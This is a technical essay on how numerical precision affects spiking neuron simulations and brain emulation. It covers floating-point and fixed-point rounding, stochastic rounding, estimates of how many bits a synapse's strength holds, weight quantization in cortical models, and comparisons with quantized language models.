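Exact voltages do not guarantee exact spike times. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues point out in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* that a clock-driven program, which updates every neuron at each tick, normally places spikes on the ticks. Even with the exact voltage formula, the example cell therefore fires at 13.9 ms instead of 13.86 ms. If a voltage rises above threshold and falls back between two ticks, the program misses the spike. A program can calculate when the voltage crossed the threshold within a step, but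 it then has to process incoming spikes one by one, in order.

Shorter steps are expensive. Brette and colleagues estimate the cost of one simulated second as

c_U · N/Δt + c_P · F · N · p

where N is the number of neurons, F their average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron, while c_U and c_P are the costs of one neuron update and one spike delivery. At 1 spike per second, 10,000 synapses and 0.1 ms steps, each neuron needs 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries. An update usually costs more than a delivery, so cutting the step to 0.01 ms would multiply the larger part of the bill by ten.

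Vidybida and Shchur (2017), in *Information reduction in a reverberatory neuronal network*, compared small errors in voltage with small errors in timing. They simulated nine leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that excite one another. After an initial stimulus, the network either fell silent or settled into one of 102 repeating patterns. They then disturbed each pattern at every point in its cycle and checked whether the network returned to it. Of the 102 patterns, 81 survived every test when one neuron's voltage changed by up to 0.1%, 10 when it changed by up to 1%, and 31 when the arrival of one spike shifted by a single 0.1 ms step. FP16 rounds a number by at most 0.05% and BF16 by at most 0.4%, so in this network one FP16 rounding is less disruptive than shifting one spike by 0.1 ms. But a simulator rounds at every step, and nine neurons without inhibition are a poor model of a brain.

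### A voltage that freezes

Rounding becomes the larger problem when it cancels every update, as it did in the BF16 cell that never fired. FP16 can stall in the same way. Suppose a cell has a resting voltage of −70 mV and a time constant of 20 ms, and recent input has raised it to −65 mV. With no further input, the voltage should leak back to rest. In a 0.1 ms step it should fall by

(0.1/20) × 5 mV = 0.025 mV

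FP16 values near −65 mV are 0.0625 mV apart. The new voltage, −65.025 mV, is closer to −65 than to −65.0625, so the computer rounds it back to −65 at every step and the voltage never changes.

The leak rounds to zero whenever the voltage is less than 6.25 mV from rest, because 0.5% of 6.25 mV is half the gap between neighbouring values. Six 1 mV inputs arriving a second apart should each fade long before the next one arrives, but without the leak they add up to 6 mV. Another weak input that should have no effect might then trigger a spike.

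One fix is to store the voltage relative to rest. The starting value is then 5 mV, where FP16 values are only about 0.004 mV apart. The 0.025 mV update rounds to 0.023 mV, so the voltage falls at nearly the right rate. The spacing shrinks as the voltage falls, which keeps the leak working almost all the way to rest. In a fixed-point format the spacing is constant, and the leak can still stall near rest.

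The other fix is stochastic rounding. The update of 0.025 mV is 40% of the 0.0625 mV gap between neighbouring values, so the computer lowers the voltage by the whole gap with a probability of 40% and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This makes the average change the correct 0.025 mV. After 10 ms the average voltage is the correct value of about −67 mV, and individual runs differ from it by roughly 0.2 mV, which is less than the 0.5 mV of noise assumed in the earlier estimate of how many bits are needed.

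### Tests on single neurons

Hopkins and colleagues tested rounding methods on the Izhikevich neuron, a point model that can imitate many firing patterns with only two variables:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − w + I

dw/dt = a(bv − w)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, and I is the input. The recovery variable w changes more slowly than v and makes the cell harder to excite after it fires. The values of a and b depend on the type of cell. When v reaches a peak value, the program records a spike and resets both variables.

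An early discovery was that the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, was cutting off the extra digits of constants instead of rounding them. In the s16.15 format, this turns 0.04 into about 0.039978. The equation multiplies this constant by v², which is 4,225 at −65 mV, so the error becomes 0.09 mV per millisecond, equivalent to removing about 2% of the input current used in the main test. Hopkins and colleagues fixed this by storing every constant below 1 with 32 bits after the binary point and keeping those bits through each multiplication.

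In the main test, they gave the model a constant input and compared the time of its 650th spike with the time from the same solver in FP64. Both used 0.1 ms steps. They tried four solvers and two types of cell. The table gives the results for one of the second-order Runge-Kutta solvers. A minus sign means the spike came too early. The stochastic figures are averages of 100 runs.

| Cell type | Fixed-point word | Always rounding down | Rounding to nearest | Stochastic rounding |
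|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular spiking | 32 bits | −173 ms | −2 ms | −1 ms |
| Fast spiking | 32 bits | 19 ms | −40 ms | 2 ms |
| Regular spiking | 16 bits | −22,786 ms | no spikes | 363 ms |
| Fast spiking | 16 bits | −2,391 ms | 893 ms | 517 ms |

With FP32, the 650th spike was 7 ms late in the regular-spiking cell and 3 ms early in the fast-spiking one. These errors are tiny, since the spikes came after 69 and 165 seconds of simulated time. In the real neurons that Mainen and Sejnowski recorded, spike times varied by about 31 ms after less than a second of constant current, so even the worst 32-bit result in the table would be hard to notice in a living cell.

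In 16-bit arithmetic, the rounding method determines whether the model works. The format had 7 bits after the binary point. Rounding to nearest turned an intermediate result in the regular-spiking cell into zero, and the cell never fired. Stochastic rounding restored the spikes, but they came late. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that rescaling the variables to make better use of the 16 bits would help further.

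Stochastic rounding worked as well with six random bits per rounding as with the full number, but with fewer than four it gave poor results for the regular-spiking cell. It added about 30% to the running time of one solver. Adding a little random noise to the input current instead takes less computation, because it needs one random number per step rather than one per multiplication. Even the smallest amount of noise improved the FP32 results in every case. However, noise was less reliable than stochastic rounding in fixed point, and too much of it made the average spike time drift.

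Hopkins and colleagues plotted the third spike of a cell next to a highly accurate solution from the program Mathematica. All the formats except the version that always rounded down gave nearly the same curve as FP64, and this whole group lagged slightly behind Mathematica. The lag came from the solver's own error, so more precise arithmetic would not have removed it.

In *Spark*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) used the simulator of the same name to run three neuron models in FP16: leaky integrate-and-fire, Hodgkin-Huxley, and "adaptive exponential", which adds a steep upswing and a slow adaptation current to the integrate-and-fire model. They drove each model with a randomly fluctuating current for one second, repeated this 100 times, and compared the spikes with those from Brian 2, an established simulator, running in 32 bits. Most of the distances between spike trains were close to zero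 on two standard measures. Sometimes one simulator produced a spike that the other did not, but their spikes usually lined up again soon afterwards.

This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because both the solvers and the number formats differed. Spark used forward Euler or a variant of it, while Brian 2 used the best solver available for each model. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the solvers, and solver error and rounding error may also have partly cancelled. One second is also too short to reveal slow drift. Franco and Gershenson warn that FP16 requires care with the range of values and the order of operations, and that exponentials can become unstable. They recommend higher precision for the parts of a model that need it.

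FP16 also saves memory. *Full Feature Spiking Neural Network Simulation on Micro-Controllers for Neuromorphic Applications* (2026) describes how switching from FP32 to FP16 let a small network of Izhikevich neurons fit on a microcontroller that had been 2 megabytes short of memory.

Integers can also reproduce floating-point spike times exactly. Vidybida and Shchur represent each voltage by a pair of integers, and report that under long random inputs such a neuron fired on the same 0.1 ms ticks as its floating-point counterpart. But neighbouring voltages in their network differed by only about one part in 400 billion, so the experiment doesn't show that a few bits are enough.

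### Networks on integer chips

Small errors in single neurons could still add up to a large error in a network. Researchers usually test for this by comparing spike statistics, because chaos soon makes the individual spikes differ. Schöfmann and colleagues ran their cortical model for 15 simulated minutes on AI processors and compared it with NEST, a widely used simulator for ordinary computers. Firing rates, spike irregularity and correlations between neurons all agreed closely, including in a version with 16-bit synaptic weights and stochastic rounding. The smaller weights saved memory but no time, because the processors handle data in units of at least 32 bits.

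Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the brain, often omit floating point to save energy and space. This can make simulation slow at fine time steps. SpiNNaker's designers intended it for 1 ms steps, and Schöfmann and colleagues note that an early version of the cortical model with 0.1 ms steps ran 20 times slower than real time on it. A later version reached real time by dividing up the work differently.

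Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran a model of an entire adult fruit fly brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The model has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 15 million connections. The chips used fixed-point voltages, forward Euler steps and 9-bit weights. To test the simulation, the researchers stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten trials with its rate in Brian 2.

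Most neurons fired at similar rates in both versions, but one group fired faster on the chips and the most active neurons fired more slowly. Wang and colleagues traced the faster group to a limit on the size of the weights, which affected only 0.007% of them, and the slower group to a simpler way of delivering the stimulus. A simulation on an ordinary computer with just these two changes reproduced the chips' firing rates, so fixed-point rounding can explain little of the difference. Lengthening the time step from 0.1 to 1 ms also preserved the general pattern and made the model run about four times faster. But comparing average rates is a lenient test, and only a few hundred neurons were active.

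Ye (2026) made a stricter comparison in *FPGAFly*, simulating the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly on a single reconfigurable chip. The model has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. Its full version needs 41 bits per neuron: 18 for voltage, 18 for synaptic input and 5 to time the brief pause after a spike. This was too much for the chip's memory, so Ye tried to fit the same information into 24 bits.

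The successful 24-bit format keeps the original spacing for ordinary values and uses coarser spacing for unusually large ones. Over 20-second runs with four kinds of visual input, the whole population's activity had a correlation of at least 0.99 with that of the 41-bit version, and average firing rates differed by less than 0.25 spikes per second. However, only 42% of individual spikes matched exactly, so the format would be precise enough for an emulation that only had to reproduce the population's activity, but not for one that had to reproduce every spike.

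Another 24-bit format, which used coarser spacing for all the voltages and inputs, lost 62.6% of the spikes. Its correlation with the 41-bit version never exceeded about 0.41. Since both formats used 24 bits, the difference in results came from how they divided those bits.

Ye also used the model to recognise handwritten digits, with a separately trained program reading the answer from the neurons' activity. The network badly distorted by rounding got 87.8% right, compared with 86.9% for the 41-bit version. A model can therefore do a task well even when its internal activity is badly distorted, and someone who checked an emulation only by its performance could miss the distortion.

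The 41-bit version also has rounding errors. It stores voltages relative to rest in steps of 1/128 mV, and the leak removes about 0.5% of the voltage every 0.1 ms. Once a voltage is within 0.78 mV of rest, that loss is less than half a step and rounds to zero, so the voltage stays there without synaptic input. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so the leak is missing from about a ninth of the range between rest and threshold. The 42% figure measures agreement with this version, not how well either version solves the original equations.

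### Which quantities need more bits?

Quantities that change quickly tolerate coarse numbers best. A synaptic current that fades within 5 ms takes any rounding error with it. Slow variables are harder because each update is a tiny fraction of the total. If a variable decays with time constant τ, each step removes a fraction Δt/τ of its value. Rounding to nearest will not stall the decay if the number of significant bits is at least

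log₂(τ/Δt)

With 0.1 ms steps, the formula gives about 6 bits for a 5 ms current and about 13.3, rounded up to 14, for an adaptation current that lasts one second. The table uses the same formula to show the slowest decay each format can follow.

| Format | Significant bits | Longest time constant with 0.1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 26 ms |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.2 seconds |
| FP32 | 24 | 28 minutes |
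| FP64 | 53 | about 28,500 years |

The significant bits include a leading 1 that the format does not need to store. The limits assume that the program stores each variable relative to its resting value. They are generous, because an update just large enough to change the stored value can still be wrong by almost a factor of two. A program can get around the limits by updating slow variables less often, so that each update is larger. Synaptic weights may change over hours or days, which makes learning more demanding than anything in the table.

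The simulation's clock is the extreme case, because the elapsed time keeps growing while the step stays the same size. If a program stores the time in milliseconds as an FP32 number and adds 0.1 at each step, the clock stops at about 35 minutes of simulated time. In FP16 it stops at 256 ms. Counting the steps with a 64-bit integer avoids the problem for millions of years of simulated time.

Kimpson and colleagues saw this failure in their chemical simulations. When they used BF16 for everything, including the clock, the simplest model produced an average of 16 molecules instead of 20. In another model, a gene switched on so rarely that its rate was lost when the program added it to much larger ones, and the average amount of its product fell from 0.44 to 0.006. Stochastic rounding largely corrected both errors. With stochastic rounding, a three-gene oscillator still averaged 122 molecules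 in BF16 instead of 56, but it averaged 52 in FP16. Stochastic rounding is unbiased but still adds random error, which can be too large for a sensitive system in a format as coarse as BF16.

Voltages need the most accuracy near the threshold. The adaptive exponential neuron contains the term exp((u − θ)/D), which magnifies errors in the voltage u. Here θ marks the start of the upswing, and D is often about 2 mV. Near −50 mV, rounding to BF16 can shift the voltage by 0.125 mV, which changes the exponential by about 6%. FP16 keeps that change below 1%, but its largest value is 65,504, or about e^11.1, so the exponential overflows once the voltage is about 22 mV above θ. The program must end the spike or cap the exponential before then.

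Some of the channel-opening rates in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are also easy to miscalculate. They have the form x/(exp(x) − 1), which should be very close to 1 when x is small. For x = 0.00078, FP16 rounds exp(x) to 1.00098 and gives 0.8. At x = 0, the formula divides zero by zero. A program can avoid both problems by using the approximation 1 − x/2 for small x.

The order of additions also affects the result. If a program adds two inputs of 0.02 mV separately to an FP16 voltage of −65 mV, both are lost to rounding. If it adds the inputs together first, their total of 0.04 mV moves the voltage to the next FP16 value, −64.9375 mV. A parallel computer may add the same numbers in a different order each time and so produce different spikes from identical starting conditions. Ye prevented this by delivering spikes in a fixed order, which makes runs repeatable but not more accurate.

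The evidence therefore favours mixing formats for point neurons. FP32 is accurate enough for almost everything except clocks and very slow variables. Sixteen bits can work for fast variables and much of the multiplication, if running totals stay in a wider format or the computer rounds stochastically.

### Cells with many compartments

All the tests of neuron equations described here, including Spark's test of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, used point neurons. Models that divide a cell into compartments must also calculate the current between neighbouring compartments, which is proportional to the difference between their voltages. That difference is often much smaller than either voltage.

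Suppose two neighbouring compartments of a modelled neuron are at −65.00 and −64.98 mV. FP16 stores both voltages as −65, so the computed current between them is zero. Storing the voltages relative to rest helps while the cell is quiet, but less when it is active. At 20.00 and 20.02 mV above rest, FP16 gives a difference of 0.0156 mV instead of 0.02, so the computed current is 22% too small. In FP32 the same difference is correct to within about 0.01%.

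Small compartments react very quickly to their neighbours, so forward Euler needs extremely short steps to remain stable. Simulators commonly use implicit methods instead, which solve for the new voltages of all the compartments together. The solution requires a long series of divisions and subtractions along the branches, and rounding errors can pass from one operation to the next. The leak and the flow of current between neighbours should damp many of these errors, so detailed models might tolerate FP32 well, but FP32's success with point neurons does not prove that they will.

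A useful test would simulate one detailed neuron in FP64, FP32 and a mixture of FP32 and FP16, with the same solver and time step each time. It would have to compare dendritic spikes as well as the soma's output, because a rounding error could eliminate a dendritic spike without changing the cell's output in that trial.

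## How many bits does a synapse's strength hold?

A point neuron has one voltage but may have 10,000 synapses, each with its own weight, so the weights take up much of the memory in a large simulation. The NEST simulator stores each weight in 64 bits (Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2021, *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks*). A real synapse is much less precise. Two kinds of evidence bear on how many bits an emulation needs. Anatomists have estimated how finely the brain sets a synapse's strength, and modellers have tested how coarse the weights can be before a simulated network behaves differently.

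### Size as a stand-in for strength

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus sit on spines, small bulbs on thin necks that stick out from a dendrite. Nobody can measure the electrical strength of thousands of neighbouring synapses one by one, so researchers measure their size in electron microscope images instead. Larger synapses tend to have more receptors and more packets of neurotransmitter ready for release. In rat cortex, differences in contact area accounted for 73% to 86% of the variation in receptor numbers, according to *Layer-specific distribution and expression pattern of AMPA- and NMDA-type glutamate receptors*.

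A synapse's size is still an imperfect guide to its strength. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* notes that the relation between a synapse's size and the response it produces is poorly understood in cat visual cortex. It also describes recordings from pairs of rat neurons in which responses varied 20-fold between pairs. In simulations, differences in release probability accounted for most of this variation. A precise measurement of size may therefore give only a rough value for strength, which is also a problem for anyone trying to read weights from a brain scan.

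### Pairs with the same history

Sometimes an axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same incoming spikes and are exposed to nearly the same activity in the receiving cell. If this activity determined their strength exactly, they would be the same size. The difference in their sizes therefore shows how much randomness is involved when the brain sets a synapse's strength.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used this method on a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus. The block had 287 complete spines but only ten suitable pairs, so they added seven pairs from two other rats. For each pair, they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the two spine head volumes divided by their mean. The median CV was 0.083 for these pairs, and 0.39 when an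 axon's two synapses were on different dendrites. Synapses on different dendrites were no more alike than randomly chosen ones.

The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To count the distinguishable sizes in this range, Bartol and colleagues spaced them so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Each size is then larger than the one before by a factor of 1 + 2 × CV × z, where z is about 1.015 for this threshold. The number of sizes is

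N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

and log₂(26) is about 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. Bartol and colleagues consider 4.7 bits a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines could make matched synapses look less alike than they are.

This precision is surprising, because the same synapses often fail to release any transmitter. Bartol and colleagues suggest that a synapse adjusts its size according to its average activity over several minutes. If a spike releases transmitter with probability p, the number of spikes needed to bring the variation down to a given CV is

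n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

With a 50% chance of release and a CV of 0.083, this is about 145 spikes, or 2.4 minutes at one spike per second. With a 10% chance, it is about 1,306 spikes, or 22 minutes.

### Why the estimates differ

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the same block of hippocampus again with a different method. They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and started a bin with the smallest. Every spine whose CV with that first one was below the median for matched pairs went into the same bin, and the next larger spine started a new bin. This produced 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. They then calculated the entropy

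H = Σ pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the fraction of spines in bin i. The result was 4.1 bits, compared with 4.6 if every bin had held the same number of spines.

The new method is less sensitive to unusual spines. Adding one very large spine from an older dataset raises its count from 24 to 25, whereas the 2015 method's count rises from 26 to 39. But the bin width still depends on only ten pairs. Their median CV was 0.12, higher than the 0.083 reported earlier, probably in large part because Samavat and colleagues used the standard deviation formula that corrects for small samples, which makes the result 1.41 times as large for two measurements. With a CV of 0.12, the 2015 formula gives about 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits.

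Precision also differs between brain regions. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) found only five sizes in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. The number rose to ten after long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that researchers can induce by stimulating them.

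Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, estimated the information without using matched pairs. They collected spine measurements from several mammals, including humans, and assumed that a spine's size fluctuates with the number of molecules of actin, the protein that supports its shape. They obtained 1.9 to 3.4 bits from volumes and surface areas. Raising or lowering the assumed noise by half could change the estimate by as much as 40%.

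| Source | Synapses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat hippocampus, area CA1 | 4.7 bits |
| Samavat and colleagues (2024) | Rat hippocampus, area CA1 | 4.1 to 4.6 bits |
| Samavat and colleagues (2022) | Rat dentate gyrus | 2 bits, or 3 after potentiation |
| Karbowski and Urban | Several mammals and brain regions | 1.9 to 3.4 bits |

All these estimates are far below the 11 significant bits of FP16. The number of bits a computer needs also depends on how it spaces the values. Thirty-two values (5 bits) can cover a 60-fold range if each is 14% larger than the last, and rounding then changes a weight by at most about 7%. With equal spacing, the same accuracy for the weakest synapses would take about 420 values, or 9 bits. Fixed-point formats use equal spacing, while floating-point formats are closer to spacing values by a constant percentage.

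### One switch and a lot of drift?

Synapses might instead fall into a few classes. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 excitatory cells of the same type in a mouse's visual cortex. The synapses' sizes fitted two overlapping groups better than one. About 77% of synapses belonged to a group with a typical spine volume of 0.04 cubic micrometres, and the rest to a group with a typical volume of 0.17.

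In 160 cases, exactly two synapses connected the same two cells, often on different branches. If one synapse belonged to the large group, the other usually did too, with a correlation of 0.64 between their groups. After accounting for group, the remaining differences in size showed no clear correlation. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that activity may flip a synapse between two states, and that much of the remaining variation comes from spontaneous fluctuations. In other experiments, spines kept changing size even when drugs blocked neural activity.

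If this is right, the activity of the two connected cells sets only about one bit of a synapse's strength. It is too early to conclude that an emulation need only copy each synapse's state exactly and could draw the rest of its strength at random from the right distribution, because activity confined to one part of a dendrite could also cause the remaining variation. Bartol and colleagues' pairs were only a few micrometres apart and matched very closely, which fits this explanation. But Dorkenwald and colleagues found that the groups two synapses belonged to were less correlated when the synapses were close together (0.53) than when they were far apart (0.75).

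The two groups also disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included all the excitatory synapses on these cells, most of which came from axons of unknown origin. The researchers think mixing several cell types hides the pattern. Until someone repeats the analysis for many types of connection, a modeller cannot safely store every synapse's strength as one bit.

### Distinguishable sizes are not bits of memory

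Counting distinguishable sizes overstates how much information a size carries, because neighbouring sizes overlap. For a rough correction, assume that spine volumes follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the volumes form a bell curve. Santuy, Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *Study of the Size and Shape of Synapses*, found this pattern in the contact areas of 6,891 synapses in rat cortex. In Samavat and colleagues' data from area CA1, the logarithm of spine volume would then have a standard deviation of about 0.86. If random variation between matched synapses contributes 0.12 of this, the information is

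log₂(0.86 / 0.12) ≈ 2.8 bits

Even this estimate may be too high. If the differences between matched synapses also follow a bell curve, a median CV of 0.12 implies a standard deviation of about 0.18, which lowers the estimate to 2.3 bits. Both estimates are within Karbowski and Urban's range.

A synapse's strength affects the brain only through the synapse's responses to spikes, which vary from one spike to the next. Even excluding spikes that release no neurotransmitter, the coefficient of variation of the responses at a single synapse is mostly 30% to 60%, according to *The Small and Dynamic Pre-primed Pool at the Release Site*. A 7% rounding error in the strength would be hard to detect in any one response, though it would not average out over many.

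*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read from a synapse and what a network can store and retrieve through its spikes. The observer could read at most log₂(n) bits from a synapse with n possible strengths, and the network may recover far less. By the same measure, choosing one of 1,000 possible partner cells takes about 10 bits, so a synapse's location could carry more information than its strength.

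Memory can also work when synapses have a limited number of possible strengths. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that such synapses can store about as much as continuous ones, provided that the number of synapses per neuron stays below a limit, which is similar to the numbers found in real brains. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, analysed networks that can store many patterns of activity even though each synapse has just two strengths. Neither result gives the capacity of a real brain. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) notes that there was no established framework for measuring the information in connections, and proposes one for simple memory networks.

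### Coarse weights in a simulated cortex

Dasbach and colleagues tested the effect of less precise weights in the model of a small patch of cortex that Schöfmann and colleagues later ran with 16-bit weights. Its neurons form eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers, with about 299 million connections. The weights come from three bell curves, each with a standard deviation equal to 10% of its mean. Dasbach and colleagues rounded every weight to the nearest of a small set of equally spaced values and kept all other calculations in FP64.

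They compared three statistics with those of the original network: each neuron's firing rate, the irregularity of its spikes, and the correlations between pairs of neurons. For each statistic, they measured the largest gap between the two networks' cumulative distributions. They counted a gap as an error only if it was larger than the gaps between randomly generated versions of the original. Each run simulated 15 minutes of activity because correlations measured over ten seconds looked the same as those of spikes placed at random times.

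In the first version of the network, all neurons in a population had the same number of inputs. Dasbach and colleagues began with a naive scheme that divided the range of weights within five standard deviations of the mean into equal bins and stored each weight as the middle of its bin. The scheme needed 16 values, or 4 bits, before the errors reliably disappeared. With two values, each lay 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so both the weights and the firing rates were much too spread out. Three values worked well because they happened to give nearly the right spread, but four did worse.

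They then adjusted the range so that the rounded weights kept their original standard deviation. With two values, this meant placing them one standard deviation on either side of the mean. One bit per weight was then enough to match all three statistics.

Each neuron adds up thousands of small inputs. If wⱼ is the weight of input j and νⱼ its firing rate, the average input is proportional to Σ wⱼνⱼ and its variance over time to Σ wⱼ²νⱼ. In a network like this one, these two sums largely determine how the neuron fires, so rounding can change every weight without much effect if both sums stay roughly the same and still vary about as much from neuron to neuron as they did before.

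In the second version, the number of inputs varied by chance from neuron to neuron, and a single value for each of the three kinds of connection was enough. If neurons average 1,000 inputs, one neuron might have about 32 more or fewer, which changes its total input by 3.2%. Variation in the weights changes the total by only about 0.3%, so removing it makes little difference, and individual weights in this network need no bits of their own.

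### A worked example

The point neuron used in earlier examples has a threshold 20 mV above rest and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Suppose it has 1,000 excitatory synapses, each receiving two spikes per second at random times. Equal numbers of synapses have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 mV. Without the threshold, the voltage would average 12 mV above rest, with a standard deviation of 2.2 mV.

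Now suppose that each weight has only one bit. A naive scheme might divide the range from 0 to 2 mV in half and use the midpoints, 0.5 and 1.5 mV. The first three groups become 0.5 mV and the last becomes 1.5 mV, which raises the average weight from 0.6 to 0.75 mV. A corrected scheme keeps the same grouping but chooses a low value a and a high value b that preserve the mean and the mean square:

3a + b = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.4

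3a² + b² = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 1.44 = 2.0

The solution is a = 0.384 mV and b = 1.248 mV.

| Weights | Stored values (mV) | Average voltage above rest | Standard deviation | Distance from average to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 | 12 mV | 2.2 mV | 3.6 standard deviations |
| Naive rounding | 0.5, 1.5 | 15 mV | 2.7 mV | 1.8 standard deviations |
| Average only | 0.6 | 12 mV | 1.9 mV | 4.2 standard deviations |
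| Corrected rounding | 0.384, 1.248 | 12 mV | 2.2 mV | 3.6 standard deviations |

Naive rounding would make the cell fire far too often. Replacing all the weights with their average would make it fire too rarely, because the voltage would fluctuate less. Corrected rounding uses the same single bit as naive rounding but preserves both the average and the fluctuations.

### Where matching the averages is not enough

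Real synaptic strengths have a longer tail than the bell curves in Dasbach and colleagues' model. *Illuminating Relationships Between the Pre- and Post-synapse* reports that spine head volume in the hippocampus varies about 180-fold. If a neuron has a few synapses of 7 mV, three of them firing together can make it spike, and the mean and variance of its total input don't capture such events. Sixteen equally spaced values from 0 to 7 mV are also too coarse for the weak synapses, because the values are 0.47 mV apart and a typical weak synapse of 0.2 mV rounds to zero. Dasbach and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which networks with long-tailed weights kept their overall firing statistics as long as each weight had at least 4 bits. They also warn that their explanation may fail when neurons fire rarely or in step.

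The weights in their model never change, whereas real synapses change during learning. In *Is a 4-bit synaptic weight resolution enough?*, Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues (2012) studied learning synapses designed for a neuromorphic chip with 4-bit weights. In their learning rule, the weight changes according to the relative timing of spikes in the two connected cells. One pair of spikes changes the weight by at most 0.5% of its range, but neighbouring 4-bit values are 6.7% apart, so the chip adds up the effects of many spike pairs before it changes the weight. Pfeil and colleagues found 4 bits sufficient for their network test, and concluded that more might not help because of the chip's other limitations. Dasbach and colleagues needed only one bit or none for fixed weights, but the networks and tests were too different to attribute the gap to learning.

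Dasbach and colleagues' model also leaves out the depletion of transmitter from one spike to the next, and Pfeil and colleagues did not study it. Even without depletion, one number cannot describe a synapse fully. A synapse that adds 1 mV on 10% of spikes has the same average effect as one that adds 0.2 mV on half of them, but its effect varies three times as much. An emulation may therefore need several numbers per synapse, each only a few bits long.

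Neither of these network studies tested whether a network with coarse weights kept a specific memory. In the worked example, suppose the cell's voltage is at its average of 12 mV above rest when 20 of the 0.6 mV synapses fire together. The voltage rises to 24 mV, and the cell spikes. If 20 of the 0.2 mV synapses fire instead, the voltage reaches only 16 mV, and the cell doesn't spike. After corrected rounding, all 40 synapses have a weight of 0.384 mV, so either group raises the voltage to about 19.7 mV. The cell's overall statistics are nearly unchanged, but it now responds the same way to both patterns.

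## What do artificial networks run at low precision show?

An artificial neural network also adds up weighted inputs. Because it has learned facts and skills, researchers can round its weights and measure how much of that learning it loses, a test that a simulated patch of cortex does not allow. Most such tests use language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Several large models with published weights now store most of them in little more than 4 bits each. A brain differs from a language model in ways that affect how rounding errors build up, so an emulation may need more precision.

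### Scale, round and clip

To quantize a weight w to b bits, a computer divides it by a scale s, rounds the result to a whole number and clips anything outside the allowed range:

q = clip(round(w / s), −Q, Q), where Q = 2^(b−1) − 1

Quantization stores an integer q for each weight w and later uses s · q in place of w. The scale s is usually the size of the largest weight divided by Q, the largest value q can take (7 with 4 bits), so that no weight needs clipping.

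For example, the four weights 0.62, −0.33, 0.18 and −0.70 have a scale s of 0.70/7 = 0.1 and are stored as the integers 6, −3, 2 and −7. Rounding changes no weight by more than 0.03. If a fifth weight of 7.0 shares the scale, s rises to 1 and most of the information in the first four is lost.

| Original weight | Stored value, s = 0.1 | Stored value when an outlier raises s to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.6 | 1 |
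| −0.33 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −0.7 | −1 |

Keeping the scale at 0.1 would preserve the small weights but clip the outlier from 7.0 to 0.7. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) describes such outliers as the main obstacle to 4-bit networks.

The common remedy is to give each small block of weights its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own block. The MXFP4 format uses one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and takes 4.5 bits per weight, as *QATFactory* (2026) notes. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the magnitudes a 4-bit floating-point number can take before scaling: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

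These formats would not automatically suit synapses. If a block contains a rare 7 mV synapse, its scale is about 7/6 = 1.17 mV and the smallest value above zero is 0.58 mV, so a typical weak synapse of 0.2 mV still rounds to zero. A modeller could avoid this by putting synapses of similar strength in the same block. This is possible because the program has to store each synapse's target anyway, so it can list the synapses in any order.

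### Rounding a finished network

In post-training quantization, engineers quantize a network after training it. Eight bits are enough. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) found no loss at 8 bits in any of the models or tests it covered, whichever rounding method it used. For 4-bit weights or activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next), it calls closing the gap with the original network "an open challenge".

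Some methods work better than rounding each weight to the nearest value. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) explain in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that newer methods run sample inputs through the network and look for the rounding that changes each layer's output least. The corrected one-bit weights in the earlier synapse example similarly preserve a neuron's total input, but make individual weights less accurate.

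Many methods also multiply a layer's inputs by one matrix and its weights by the inverse, which spreads each outlier over many values without changing the layer's output. This would be awkward in a spiking model, because inputs that were mostly zeros would become mostly nonzero, and the model could no longer save computation by skipping silent neurons.

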